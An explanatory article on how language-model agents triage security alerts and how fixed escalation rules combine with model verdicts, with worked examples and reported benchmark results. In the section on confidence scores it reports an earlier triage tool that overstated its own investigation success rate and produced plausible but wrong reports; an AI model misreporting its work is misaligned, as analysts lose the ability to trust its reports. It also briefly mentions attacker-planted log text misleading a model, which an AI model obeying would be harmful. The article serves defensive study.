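# Model judgement and fixed escalation rules in AI agents that triage security alerts

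## What a triage agent decides about a security alert

A security alert is a record that a detection tool raises when activity on a computer system matches a suspicious pattern. Triage is the first decision about an alert, whether to close it or escalate it to an analyst. Junior analysts and scripts used to make that decision. Security teams now hand part of it to agents, programs in which a large language model can query other systems before it answers. When an agent closes an alert, its handling ends without a human analyst seeing it. In most designs, fixed rules that run as ordinary code settle some alerts before the model sees them and overrule some of its answers. How a design divides decisions between the model and the rules affects how many attacks go unseen, how many harmless alerts reach analysts, and what an auditor can later reconstruct.

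### Where alerts come from

The analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. SOCs are usually small, commonly with two to ten people.

Triage agents receive some of their alerts from cloud providers. GuardDuty, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, monitors the log of management requests in a customer's account and raises an alert, which AWS calls a finding, when a request looks unusual for that account. Other alerts come from endpoint agents, programs on laptops and servers that record which processes start and what they connect to. (These "agents" are conventional software, not language models.) A third source is the central log system, or SIEM (security information and event management). According to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government,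 a SIEM gathers logs from across the network, compares them with a baseline of ordinary activity and applies detection rules to them.

The mix of alerts varies by organisation. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the security staff surveyed said endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users. At the large internet company studied in *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 80% of the alerts that still needed a person after filtering came from cloud systems and 12% from office Windows machines.

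### Why most alerts are harmless

Attacks are rare, and rarity alone is enough to fill the queue with harmless alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rules, credits the argument to the researcher Axelsson. Let p be the share of logged events that belong to an attack, r the share of those events that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. Then

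share of alerts that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a company logs a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events raises about 1,010 alerts, and 1% of them are real. Reducing the false alarm rate to one in ten thousand raises that share to only about 9%.

Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024). The alerts came from four years at an American supercomputing centre, whose security operations centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% related to attacks that succeeded. At least 27% came from attempts that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule might flag an outdated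 version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. Better detection rules help little with benign triggers, because the rules are already working as intended. Whoever triages the alert has to know, or find out, what is normal in that organisation.

The centre runs a deliberately open research network, and the data cover only network alerts, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. The volume will differ too. According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, reported volumes range from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand, and no standard benchmark exists. Its figure for the median organisation, roughly 100 a day, matches the one in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), which is based on a survey by the vendor Prophet Security, so the two figures probably come from the same source.

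### What a wrong decision costs

A false escalation, meaning a harmless alert that goes to an analyst, takes up the analyst's time. In a study with ten practitioners, Li and colleagues found that a person needs 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper from the security training institute SANS, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. An ordinary SOC does not have that many analysts. Tired analysts also start to skim alerts. In the breach of the American retailer Target, which Yang and colleagues cite, the tools had raised alerts before the attack, but the SOC did not act on them.

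A wrong closure is harder to notice than a wrong escalation. An escalated alert goes on to a second and perhaps a third tier of analysts, each of whom can correct the first decision. A closed alert leaves the queue and may receive no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

Wrongly closing one alert doesn't always mean missing the attack, because an attack often sets off several alerts and the defenders miss it only if they close them all. In a 2021 break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a single compromised server produced about 1,100 alerts as it scanned other machines and guessed passwords on them. But repetition is little protection if an agent closes alerts for a reason that fits every one of them, such as "this server always scans". Triage also can't catch attacks that raise no alert, and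 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the same period left no trace in the network alerts.

### Two alerts, step by step

The two cases that follow are invented, though the detection rules and the recommended checks are real.

A developer in Lisbon has an AWS access key, a pair of character strings that a program presents in place of a password. At three in the morning, somebody uses the key from an address in Canada to ask AWS for a second key. Intruders do this to keep access after the owner cancels the first key. GuardDuty's machine-learning model evaluates requests by who makes them, from where, and what they ask for. It flags this one as unusual and raises a finding. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists a default severity of Medium for unusual requests of this class, which can help an intruder stay in an account. If the caller had only listed the existing keys, the default would have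 been Low.

The agent next gathers evidence. When credentials may have been stolen, AWS (2026) tells customers to identify the key and the request, review the key owner's permissions, and then ask the owner whether they made the request at that time and from that address. An agent can do the first two steps with queries. For instance, the first four letters of the key show whether it is long-lived or temporary. The last step requires an answer from the owner or substitute evidence, such as a travel calendar or the location of the owner's laptop.

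Suppose the key is long-lived and powerful, the calendar shows no trip, and the laptop was in Lisbon. The model judges that somebody has stolen the key, and the alert goes to an analyst. Now suppose the calendar shows a conference in Toronto and the address belongs to a hotel there. This suggests a harmless explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. For Medium findings, AWS's *Severity levels of GuardDuty findings* advises customers to consider the resource compromised if they can neither identify the cause nor confirm that the activity was authorised. By that standard, the hotel evidence justifies asking the developer but not closing the alert.

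The second alert comes from an administrator's laptop, which runs a command in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. The command is a long string encoded in Base64, a scheme that rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. *Encoded PowerShell Detection*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, lists software deployment and vendor scripts among the legitimate uses of encoded commands. Attackers like to encode commands because a rule that searches for suspicious words won't match the encoded string.

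The agent should first decode the string, which takes a fraction of a second, and then check what happened before and after the command ran. MITRE's *Abuse of PowerShell for Arbitrary Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, recommends looking at the program that launched PowerShell and any network connections or further processes that followed. In this case, the decoded command collects a list of installed software and sends it to an internal server. The company's own deployment tool launched it, and forty other laptops ran the same command that morning. The model judges the alert benign, and the system closes it if the rules around the model allow that. If a Word document had launched the command and the decoded text had fetched a file from an unknown address, the same rule would have raised the same alert, but an analyst should then see it within minutes.

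The agent should give little weight here to the fact that the user is an administrator. Administrators routinely run scripts, which makes the harmless explanation likelier, but an intruder who had taken over the account would look the same in the log and could do more damage than with an ordinary account.

### Severity, risk score, verdict and confidence

By the end of the process, each alert can carry four values that look alike on a dashboard. The table uses the vendors' real default severities, and everything else in it is invented.

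| Value | Where it comes from | Cloud key | PowerShell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity label | The author of the detection rule, in advance | Medium | Medium |
| Risk score | A formula outside the model, from surrounding activity | 81 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Verdict | The model, after reading the evidence | Malicious | Benign |
| Confidence | The model, about its own verdict | 0.85 | 0.90 |

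The severity label reflects how serious the rule's author thought the pattern was, usually long before this alert existed. Authors rate similar behaviour differently. Elastic's *Suspicious Windows Powershell Arguments* is rated medium, and Palo Alto Networks' *PowerShell runs suspicious base64-encoded commands* is rated Low. Splunk's *Malicious PowerShell Process* is disabled by default, and it raises no finding by default even when a customer enables it. The three rules do not match exactly the same behaviour, so the comparison is rough, but a team that changed vendors could see the same laptop's alert change severity or disappear. Some labels do depend on circumstances. GuardDuty rates the use of a server's credentials from another AWS account as High, but as Medium if that account is affiliated with the customer.

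In risk-based alerting, a risk score draws on more than a single rule match. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. None of them justifies an analyst's time alone, but all three on one machine in one day may mean an infection and stolen data. The paper's formulas combine the severity label with signals such as how many different rules fired on the same machine and how rare each kind of alert is. Averaged over eight datasets, the best combination ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one about 92% of the time, compared with 72% for the severity label alone. Elastic's PowerShell rule also has a field called "risk score", but its value is fixed at 47 for every alert, whatever else is happening on the machine.

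The verdict is the model's judgement of an alert before any rule is applied, so it can differ from the final decision. For example, an alert the model judges benign can still be escalated if a rule sends every alert on an administrator's machine to an analyst.

Confidence is the easiest of the four to misread. A confidence of 0.90 beside "benign" means that the model rates the alert as almost certainly harmless, whereas a risk score of 90 means that the alert looks dangerous. The model generates the confidence number in the same way as the rest of its answer, rather than measuring it, so verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.90 may not be right nine times in ten. A team can find out only by checking many of them against the truth. Li and colleagues describe a related problem with the company's earlier language-model tool, which reported a high success rate for its own investigations. A human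 audit found that the true rate was 64.7%. Some of the tool's reports were plausible but factually wrong.

### From scripted playbooks to several agents

Automated triage is older than language models. Many SOCs run a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which carries out playbooks, scripts that set out in advance how to respond to a given event. A playbook for the cloud key might disable the key and open a ticket if the country is new and the travel calendar is empty. The simplest form of automated triage is a suppression rule, which in GuardDuty hides every finding that fits a description, including any real attack that fits it.

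Playbooks behave the same way every time, and anyone can read why they acted, but somebody has to foresee each branch. A script can decode the PowerShell string, but it cannot identify the command's purpose unless the script's author anticipated that text. The Australian guidance also warns that a badly tuned platform may classify ordinary behaviour as an incident and cut off a working system. Tsegai and colleagues see the same limit in earlier automation generally, including statistical detectors: the procedure determines how to process the evidence it has, but cannot choose what to look for next when that evidence is insufficient.

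A language-model agent can choose its next step based on what it has found. For example, it may read the decoded command, notice an unfamiliar server name and query the log for other machines that contacted that server. Some designs give the whole job to one agent, while others use a multi-agent pipeline. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline as a coordinator that routes subtasks to specialised agents. In triage, one model call typically reads the alert and picks a cloud or an endpoint path, further calls write queries and collect the results, and a last call weighs the evidence and returns the verdict. The "agents" may all be the same model with different instructions, tools and information about the case.

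Separating the judge from the investigator makes the judge less likely to adopt the investigator's first guess, because it sees the evidence without the investigator's running commentary. Tsegai and colleagues give the agent that challenges a proposed decision its own context for this reason. Separation can also introduce errors, for example when the router mistakes a stolen cloud key for a laptop problem and the judge receives irrelevant evidence. However, ordinary code can inspect what passes at each handover between calls and stop it.

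It is uncertain how many SOCs work this way in 2026, because surveys ask about AI in general, which includes far more than triage agents. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, and the most common approach, at 38%, was to use a vendor's product without customising it. Kohgadai reports that 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC and another 56% are testing or evaluating it, though the company behind that survey has an interest in the result. Large deployments do exist. The system that Li and colleagues built has handled 53,849 alerts in live operation, taking under four minutes and costing less than ten cents for each, but it traces how an attack began and does not decide which alerts to close.

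## How fixed rules and a model's verdict combine

The fixed rules around a triage model form its escalation policy, which produces the final decision on each alert. The system can often check the same condition before or after the model runs, and the order affects how much the alert costs to process and what the record contains.

### Rules that run before the model

The cheapest way to handle a known harmless alert is to close it without a model call:

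```
if matches_known_harmless(alert):
    close(alert, reason = rule_id)
```

AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* gives the example of a company that scans its own network for weaknesses. The scanner sets off port-scan findings, so the company suppresses findings of that type when they come from a server built from the scanner's disk image. Port scans from any other server still show up. A looser rule in the same document suppresses password-guessing findings against bastion hosts, the servers through which administrators enter a network, and identifies them by a tag. The rule therefore hides serious attempts along with background noise, and anyone who can edit tags can bring another server under it.

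Suppression also withholds evidence from later analysis. GuardDuty does not pass suppressed findings to the AWS services that forward alerts to other tools, so a triage agent that reads from those services never receives them. GuardDuty also leaves them out when it links separate findings into one multi-stage attack. Investigators can still look them up in GuardDuty for 90 days. AWS advises customers to suppress only findings that have repeatedly proved false in their own environment, and its *Creating suppression rules in GuardDuty* explains how to try a rule's criteria on existing findings first.

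Suppression rules tend to stay in place after the reason for them is gone. The sample rule in AWS's *Security team example* lists its date, author and reason in the description, so a reviewer can check whether the reason still applies. Microsoft suggests suppressing incidents from known test accounts only during scheduled attack exercises, which gives the rule an end date.

A rule can also send an alert straight to an analyst:

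```
if always_escalate(alert) or risk_score(alert) >= 0.9:
    escalate(alert, reason = rule_id)
```

The always-escalate condition might cover every alert on an administrator's account and every attempt to switch off logging. These alerts skip the model, so the analyst gets them sooner, the team doesn't pay for a model call, and text that an attacker has planted in a log can't mislead the model. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found that checking the risk score first avoided 19% of model calls in a simulated company network without changing any decision. But the analyst starts without the model's summary of the evidence, and the team never learns what the model would have decided.

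Some rules postpone the decision. Mandal's *LLM Security Triage with Deterministic Guardrails* describes a system at the security company Aurva that uses one model call to work out what an application normally does. Before that call, code counts the days of recorded activity. If there are too few, it returns "insufficient evidence" and the system waits for more data.

### Rules that act on the verdict

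An always-escalate condition can also run after the model and overrule a "benign" verdict:

```
verdict = model(alert)
if verdict == "benign" and always_escalate(alert):
    escalate(alert, reason = rule_id)
```

The final decision is the same as if the condition had run first. The team pays for an extra model call and gets a verdict it can later compare with what the alert turned out to be.

Some designs use such a condition to call for a second opinion. WARDEN, an agent that Zane built for a thesis, sends high-severity alerts and low-confidence results to a "challenger", which reviews the verdict before the system stores it. That takes less of an analyst's time than escalation, but it doesn't guarantee that a person sees the alert.

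Fixed rules can also overrule the model in the other direction. In Mandal's system, code rejects the label "malicious intent" for an incident unless the model's answer includes a sequence of events over time or at least one signal typical of attackers. This guards against dramatic false alarms, but the code checks only that such evidence is present, and Mandal acknowledges that it can't verify whether the model has interpreted the evidence correctly.

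A closing condition reverses the default:

```
if verdict == "benign" and confidence >= 0.9 and risk_score < 0.9:
    close(alert)
else:
    escalate(alert)
```

If the fixed rules only list conditions that always trigger escalation, the model decides every case the list doesn't cover. A rule that sets a condition for closing alerts sends every alert that doesn't meet it to an analyst, including any for which the model returned nothing usable. Such failures need a planned route. In Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, a customer chooses whether a playbook stops or skips ahead when the agent can't process an alert, and neither choice escalates the alert by itself. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent also doesn't queue alerts, so those beyond its usage limit get no automatic analysis.

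Vendors differ in how much they require before a verdict can close an alert. Google Cloud's sample playbook closes a false positive only at high confidence and sends the rest to an analyst. Elastic turns automatic closing off by default, and customers who turn it on set the confidence above which it applies. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent can resolve an alert it classifies as a false positive.

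A confidence cut-off is only useful if the model's confidence scores are reliable. Canale's fine-tuned models output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a cut-off of 0.9 stopped none of them. Anthropic uses the scores from its triage tool to show analysts where to focus, where an inaccurate score does less harm than in a rule that closes alerts.

Code can instead calculate its own measure of certainty. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that keeps a list of possible causes for each alert, with a probability for each. After every query it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using tables of how often each query gave each result when the cause was known. In one case, an alert reported a jump in failed logins and web errors, and nine possible causes started at 11% each. After two queries returned normal results, three causes remained at about 33% each. A third query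 found an administration page open to the network without a password, and the probability of that cause rose to 97%. The controller accepts a verdict only when the cause it names has reached 80% and the verdict cites a current observation that supports it. If the incident changes, the probabilities reset and older observations no longer count.

Liu and Wang evaluated this on simulated alerts about a web service, with eight possible causes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, never reached a verdict by itself in 3,389 decisions. Once the controller could end the investigation, 92% of the model's cases finished with a correct and supported verdict. The controller also reached 92% without a language model, and the best combinations reached 100%. The controller's tables therefore accounted for most of the performance in this environment, and a real team would have to build them from its own resolved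 tickets. HESP hands its verdicts to an analyst and does not close alerts itself, but a team could use the same test as a condition for closing them.

Some teams write a condition for closing alerts into the prompt. Tsegai and colleagues instruct their judge model that failing to find other suspicious events is not enough to call an alert false. Either the evidence should explain the activity as benign, or the alert itself should show no sign of attacker tools, reconnaissance or unusual behaviour. This condition would be hard to test with ordinary code. But a prompt can't enforce it, so the model can still return "benign" when the condition isn't met.

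### Limits on what may follow

The last place for a rule is between the decision and any action on the company's systems:

```
if action in ["add_note", "open_ticket"]:
    run(action)
elif action in ["isolate_host", "disable_key"]:
    request_approval(action)
else:
    refuse(action)
```

Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* describes a playbook that isolates a machine after a high-confidence "true positive" verdict on a PowerShell alert, either immediately or once a person approves. Waiting for approval slows the response, but automatic containment can disrupt harmless activity, as 2 of the 16 containment actions a day did in Canale's simulation. Permissions can also limit automatic action. Microsoft recommends granting its agent only the permissions it needs, which for cloud alerts are to read security data and manage alerts.

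These limits contain the damage from a wrong "malicious" verdict but do little about a wrong "benign" one, because even a tightly restricted agent is usually allowed to close alerts.

### A worked example with 1,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, and 20 of them come from attacks, with one alert per attack. The model escalates 17 of those 20 alerts and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

The team also has an always-escalate rule for administrator accounts and for attempts to switch off logging. The rule fires on 12 attacks, 2 of which the model missed. It also fires on 98 harmless alerts, 10 of which the model escalated too. Every alert then falls into one of four groups:

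| Who escalates | Attacks | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Model and rule | 10 | 10 |
| Model only | 7 | 39 |
| Rule only | 2 | 88 |
| Neither | 1 | 843 |

The first three rows add up to 19 attacks and 137 harmless alerts in the analysts' queue. The next table compares that result with the alternatives. Recall is the share of attacks that reach an analyst, and precision is the share of escalated alerts that are attacks.

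| Design | Attacks escalated | False escalations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 17 | 49 | 85% | 26% |
| Rule alone | 12 | 98 | 60% | 11% |
| Model and rule | 19 | 137 | 95% | 12% |
| Perfect model and rule | 20 | 98 | 100% | 17% |

The rule finds two of the three attacks that the model missed and more than doubles the queue, from 66 alerts to 156. At 15 minutes an alert, the middle of the range that Li and colleagues found for high-severity alerts, the analysts' work grows from 16.5 hours to 39.

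The last row shows the limit of improving the model. A perfect model would escalate all 20 attacks and nothing else, but the rule would still send its 98 harmless alerts to the analysts, so precision would be 17%, lower than the imperfect model achieves alone. A team that judged the model by the final queue could replace it several times without learning that the rule caused most of the false alarms.

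### Tracing a false escalation to its cause

To find out where the noise comes from, the system has to record the verdict before the policy can change it:

```
verdict, confidence = model(alert)
fired = [rule.id for rule in policy if rule.matches(alert)]
log(alert.id, verdict, confidence, fired, policy.version)

decision = policy.decide(verdict, confidence, fired)
log(alert.id, decision)
```

The code checks every rule, even after one has matched. If it stopped at the first match, the team couldn't tell whether another rule would still escalate the alert if they removed that one.

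Once an analyst has marked an escalated alert as harmless, the log shows why it was in the queue. If the verdict was "malicious" and no rule fired, the model caused the false escalation (39 alerts in the example). If the verdict was "benign" and a rule fired, the rule caused it (88 alerts). For the remaining 10, the verdict was "malicious" and a rule also fired, so correcting only the verdict or only the rule would leave the alert in the queue. When a closing condition is in use, an alert can also be escalated because the verdict was "benign" but its confidence was below the cut-off. The rule caused that escalation, although better confidence numbers might fix the problem.

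This method fails for any rule that skips the model, because there is no verdict to log. Microsoft's agent, for instance, does not triage alerts that a customer's tuning rules have already resolved. The team can instead send a random sample of the skipped alerts to the model and log its verdicts without acting on them. In the example, the rule fires on 110 alerts, and the model would have classified 90 of them (82%) as benign. A sample of 22 would estimate that share to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to show that the rule adds many alerts the model would have closed.

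The same sample would include, on average, fewer than one of the two attacks that the rule recovers, so the team would learn little about them from it. But analysts review every alert that this rule escalates, so the team will know which 12 were attacks. The team can run the model on those 12 afterwards, using the evidence available at the time, and count how many the model would have closed.

Rules that close alerts are harder to check because nobody finds out whether a closed alert was a real attack. Analysts have to review a sample of the closed alerts, and the sample may have to be large. In the example, reviewing 100 of the 844 closed alerts would have only a 12% chance of finding the one missed attack. In Microsoft's Defender Experts service, analysts validate everything that the AI classifies as noise. This protects against missed attacks but uses up some of the time that the AI saved.

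### When an escalation is worth its cost

Whether 88 more false escalations are a fair price for two more attacks depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, C_review the cost of reviewing a harmless alert, and C_miss the cost of closing an attack. Escalating wastes a review only if the alert is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_review. The expected cost of closing is p × C_miss. Escalation is cheaper when

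(1 − p) × C_review < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_review / (C_review + C_miss).

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses this threshold and treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a wasted review. The threshold is then 1/11, so an alert should go to an analyst if it has at least about a 9.1% chance of being an attack.

The rule in the example should be judged only on the 90 alerts it adds to the queue. Two of them are attacks, so p is 2.2%, and analysts review 44 harmless alerts for each attack recovered. The rule is worthwhile if missing an attack does more harm than 44 wasted reviews, or 11 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The next table shows how the answer changes with the harm a missed attack does. Its third column gives the confidence a "benign" verdict would need to justify closing the alert, assuming that the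 stated confidence matches how often the model is right.

| Cost of a miss, in reviews | Escalate if p is above | Confidence needed to close | The rule's 90 extra alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% | Not worth escalating |
| 44 | 2.2% | 97.8% | Break even |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.0% | Worth escalating |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | Worth escalating |

A confidence cut-off of 0.9 implies that missing an attack is only nine times as bad as wasting a review. Few security teams would agree with that. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 helps only if the model's stated confidence is reliable at that level.

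The rule does better than chance. The model closed 934 alerts, 3 of which were attacks, so 90 picked at random would have contained about 0.3 attacks on average, while the rule's 90 contained 2. But two attacks are very few to base a decision on. A 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.3% to 8%, so for the rule to break even, catching an attack would have to be worth somewhere between about 12 and 370 reviews. A team would need several months of logs before it could defend keeping or dropping such a rule on these grounds.

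The average can also be poor even when one of the rule's conditions works well. Suppose that 70 of the 88 extra false escalations came from routine activity on administrator accounts, where the rule recovered no attacks, and the other 18 came from attempts to switch off logging, where it recovered both attacks. The logging condition would then produce nine false escalations for each attack recovered, and the team could keep it while narrowing the administrator condition.

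The formula uses the same cost for every review, which is no longer accurate when the analysts run out of time. If the team in the example has only 30 hours for its 39 hours of work, each extra false escalation may delay the review of a real attack further down the queue. The team then has to review alerts in descending order of p, and a rule that puts every match at the front of the queue can do harm even if it passes the cost test.

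Chowdhury and Tanvir's experiment suggests how much a threshold can matter, though it used conventional classifiers on a public dataset of network traffic and simulated the analysts. One classifier missed 23,693 attacks when it escalated everything it scored at 0.5 or higher. After the researchers corrected its probabilities against known outcomes and lowered the threshold to 0.0909, it missed 2,286, but false escalations rose from 12,959 to 20,396. They made both changes at once, so the result does not separate the effect of the threshold from that of the correction.

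The design also includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, on the grounds that the classifier is unsure. At a threshold of 0.0909, the policy already escalates all of those alerts, so the safety rule never changes a decision. Logging which rules fired and whether they changed the outcome would reveal a redundant rule like this one.

### A controller that helped with one task and hurt another

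*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) measured what happens when fixed code overrules a language model across several kinds of decision. The study concerns organisational policy and includes no security alerts or attacks, but it separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the model unusually clearly.

The researchers wrote 600 tasks based on eleven short, mostly invented policy documents. The tasks were divided equally into four types: questions about a policy, compliance checks, risk classifications, and cases where policies conflicted. The correct answer was always "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review". One version of the system let a small Gemma 4 model decide and checked only its citations and the format of its record. The other added a controller, fixed code that read the retrieved policy statements and the task's context and could replace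 the model's decision.

Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2% with the controller. It changed 401 of the 600 decisions, turning 181 wrong answers into right ones and 137 right answers into wrong ones. The other 83 were wrong before and after. The net gain of 44 tasks came entirely from one kind of task:

| Task | Model decides | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Policy conflicts | 40.7% | 100% |
| Compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
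| Policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Risk classification | 70.7% | 47.3% |

The correct answer to all 150 conflict tasks was "needs review", so a rule that escalates every conflict was bound to get a perfect score on them. An always-escalate rule has perfect recall on the alerts it matches for the same reason. On the other tasks, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. The drop in risk classification is too large to be explained by chance, but the changes in compliance and policy questions could be due to chance.

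A single expert wrote the reference answers. The researchers had studied errors on these same 600 tasks while developing the controller, which should have favoured it, so the losses are harder to dismiss. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend fixed control where a policy can be stated exactly, such as an explicit prohibition, missing mandatory evidence or a required escalation. For classification and interpretation, they would let the model decide and have a person review the uncertain cases.

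## ALERT-BENCH and AIDA: the model decides alone

A team can also run a triage agent without any escalation policy and let the model's verdict stand as the final decision. Tsegai and colleagues tested this arrangement in October 2026 on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company. They tried five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, then built their own multi-agent design, AIDA. Code limits how many searches each design may run, but no fixed rule escalates an alert or keeps the model from closing one, so every false escalation and every wrongly closed alert comes from the model's judgement.

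### The benchmark

The test environment, ALERT-BENCH, uses logs that the Austrian Institute of Technology recorded in a virtual company network. *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) describes the network. In this network, programs imitate employees using mail, file storage and other services. A scripted intruder scans the servers, breaks into one through a flawed WordPress plugin, cracks passwords and gains administrator rights.

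The institute recorded eight variants of this scenario. Tsegai and colleagues chose the one with the fewest alerts, which covers four days and ten simulated employees. They replayed its logs in their original order through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM whose detection rules raised the alerts.

In ALERT-BENCH, an agent starts with only a single alert. It can search for other alerts by rule, machine and time, look up an address or a user name, count alerts, and look for sudden spikes. It must then escalate or close the alert. The labels that mark attack alerts stay hidden until scoring. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave the agent a selected recording of network traffic with each alert. Because an agent in ALERT-BENCH has to find the evidence itself, the benchmark also tests whether it looks in the right place.

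Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belong to the intrusion. A tool that guesses directory names on a web server caused 126 of these, a scan for WordPress weaknesses caused 94, a scan for running services caused three, and the intruder gaining administrator rights caused two. The 1,022 harmless alerts are similarly uniform. Three rules account for 981 of them: one for successful mail logins, one for generic notices from an intrusion detector, and one for irregularities in encrypted connections.

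All the attack alerts come from one intrusion, so the benchmark measures how many attack alerts an agent closes, not how often it misses a whole attack. Even the weakest approach escalated 67 of the 225, and an analyst who saw those would probably have noticed the intruder. An agent could much more easily miss an attack that raised only two or three alerts.

### Five ways to organise the reasoning

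All five approaches used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is old by the standards of late 2026. Each investigated every alert once. Most of the counts below are calculated from the rates and totals that Tsegai and colleagues published.

| Approach | What the model does | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | False escalations, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs up to three searches and answers | 91 | 1 |
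| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 | 69 |

The simplest approach did best, but it still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert and closed 70.2%. The researchers analysed the records of all 6,235 investigations to find out why.

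ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. An empty result doesn't rule out an attack, because the agent may have searched for the wrong thing. A directory scan, for example, requests a long list of pages that don't exist, often only once each. An agent that searches for the exact page in its alert then finds no other trace of the scan, although a search for the sender's address would probably bring up all of it.

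Closing an alert after empty searches is usually correct, so the habit is hard to notice. Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended with the alert closed. Of these closures, 937 (82%) were correct. The other 211 were attacks, and they make up about a third of the attack alerts the approaches closed. In a real queue with a smaller share of attacks, the habit would look even safer.

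The study doesn't prove that empty searches cause wrong closures, since some attack alerts may be both hard to search for and hard to judge. But comparing Direct-Prompt with ReAct suggests a causal link. On the 120 attack alerts where both found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it found no records much more often.

Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model only reinterpreted the evidence it already had, without finding any new records.

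The agents also put no more work into closing an alert than into escalating it. For each approach, the number of searches before closing and before escalating differed by at most 25%. Four of the five approaches found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one.

The five approaches often disagreed about attack alerts. A fixed rule that escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, raising recall from 59.6% to 88.4%. It would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to analysts, and the team would have paid for five investigations of every alert.

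### How AIDA works

AIDA divides the work among three language-model roles and one piece of ordinary code. An investigation runs in rounds:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches one at a time, up to five per round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary code, runs each search. It records whether the search returned records, found nothing or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with the evidence for it and a confidence. Once it has used up its searches, the code accepts nothing from it except a thesis.
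4. The Adversary checks the thesis against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the thesis or that a specific piece of evidence is missing, and it rates the strength of its objection from 0 to 1.
5. The Judge reads the thesis, the objection and the evidence. It escalates the alert, closes it, or names the missing evidence and orders another round. In the third round it has to decide.

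Each step adds an entry to the Investigation Ledger, and nothing can overwrite an earlier entry. A reviewer can therefore see what the Strategist first proposed, what the Adversary objected to and what the Judge decided. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test whether this record helps analysts find mistakes.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, and has to meet the stricter standard described earlier to close one. The code doesn't enforce that standard, which is in the Judge's prompt. It checks only the format of the answer and the order of the steps.

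The design also has no confidence cut-off. The Judge sees the Strategist's confidence and the strength of the objection, but the researchers want it to weigh the evidence itself. One of their examples shows why a cut-off would be risky. An employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist called this an attack with 0.95 confidence. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

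In practice, though, a line of code that reversed the thesis whenever the objection's strength passed 0.5 would have produced the same 1,247 decisions as the Judge. The strength was 0.2 or lower in all 1,216 cases where the Judge agreed with the Strategist, and 0.8 or higher in all 31 where it didn't. According to the Judge's prompt, a strength below 0.4 suggests the Adversary essentially agrees, so the number may influence the Judge more than intended.

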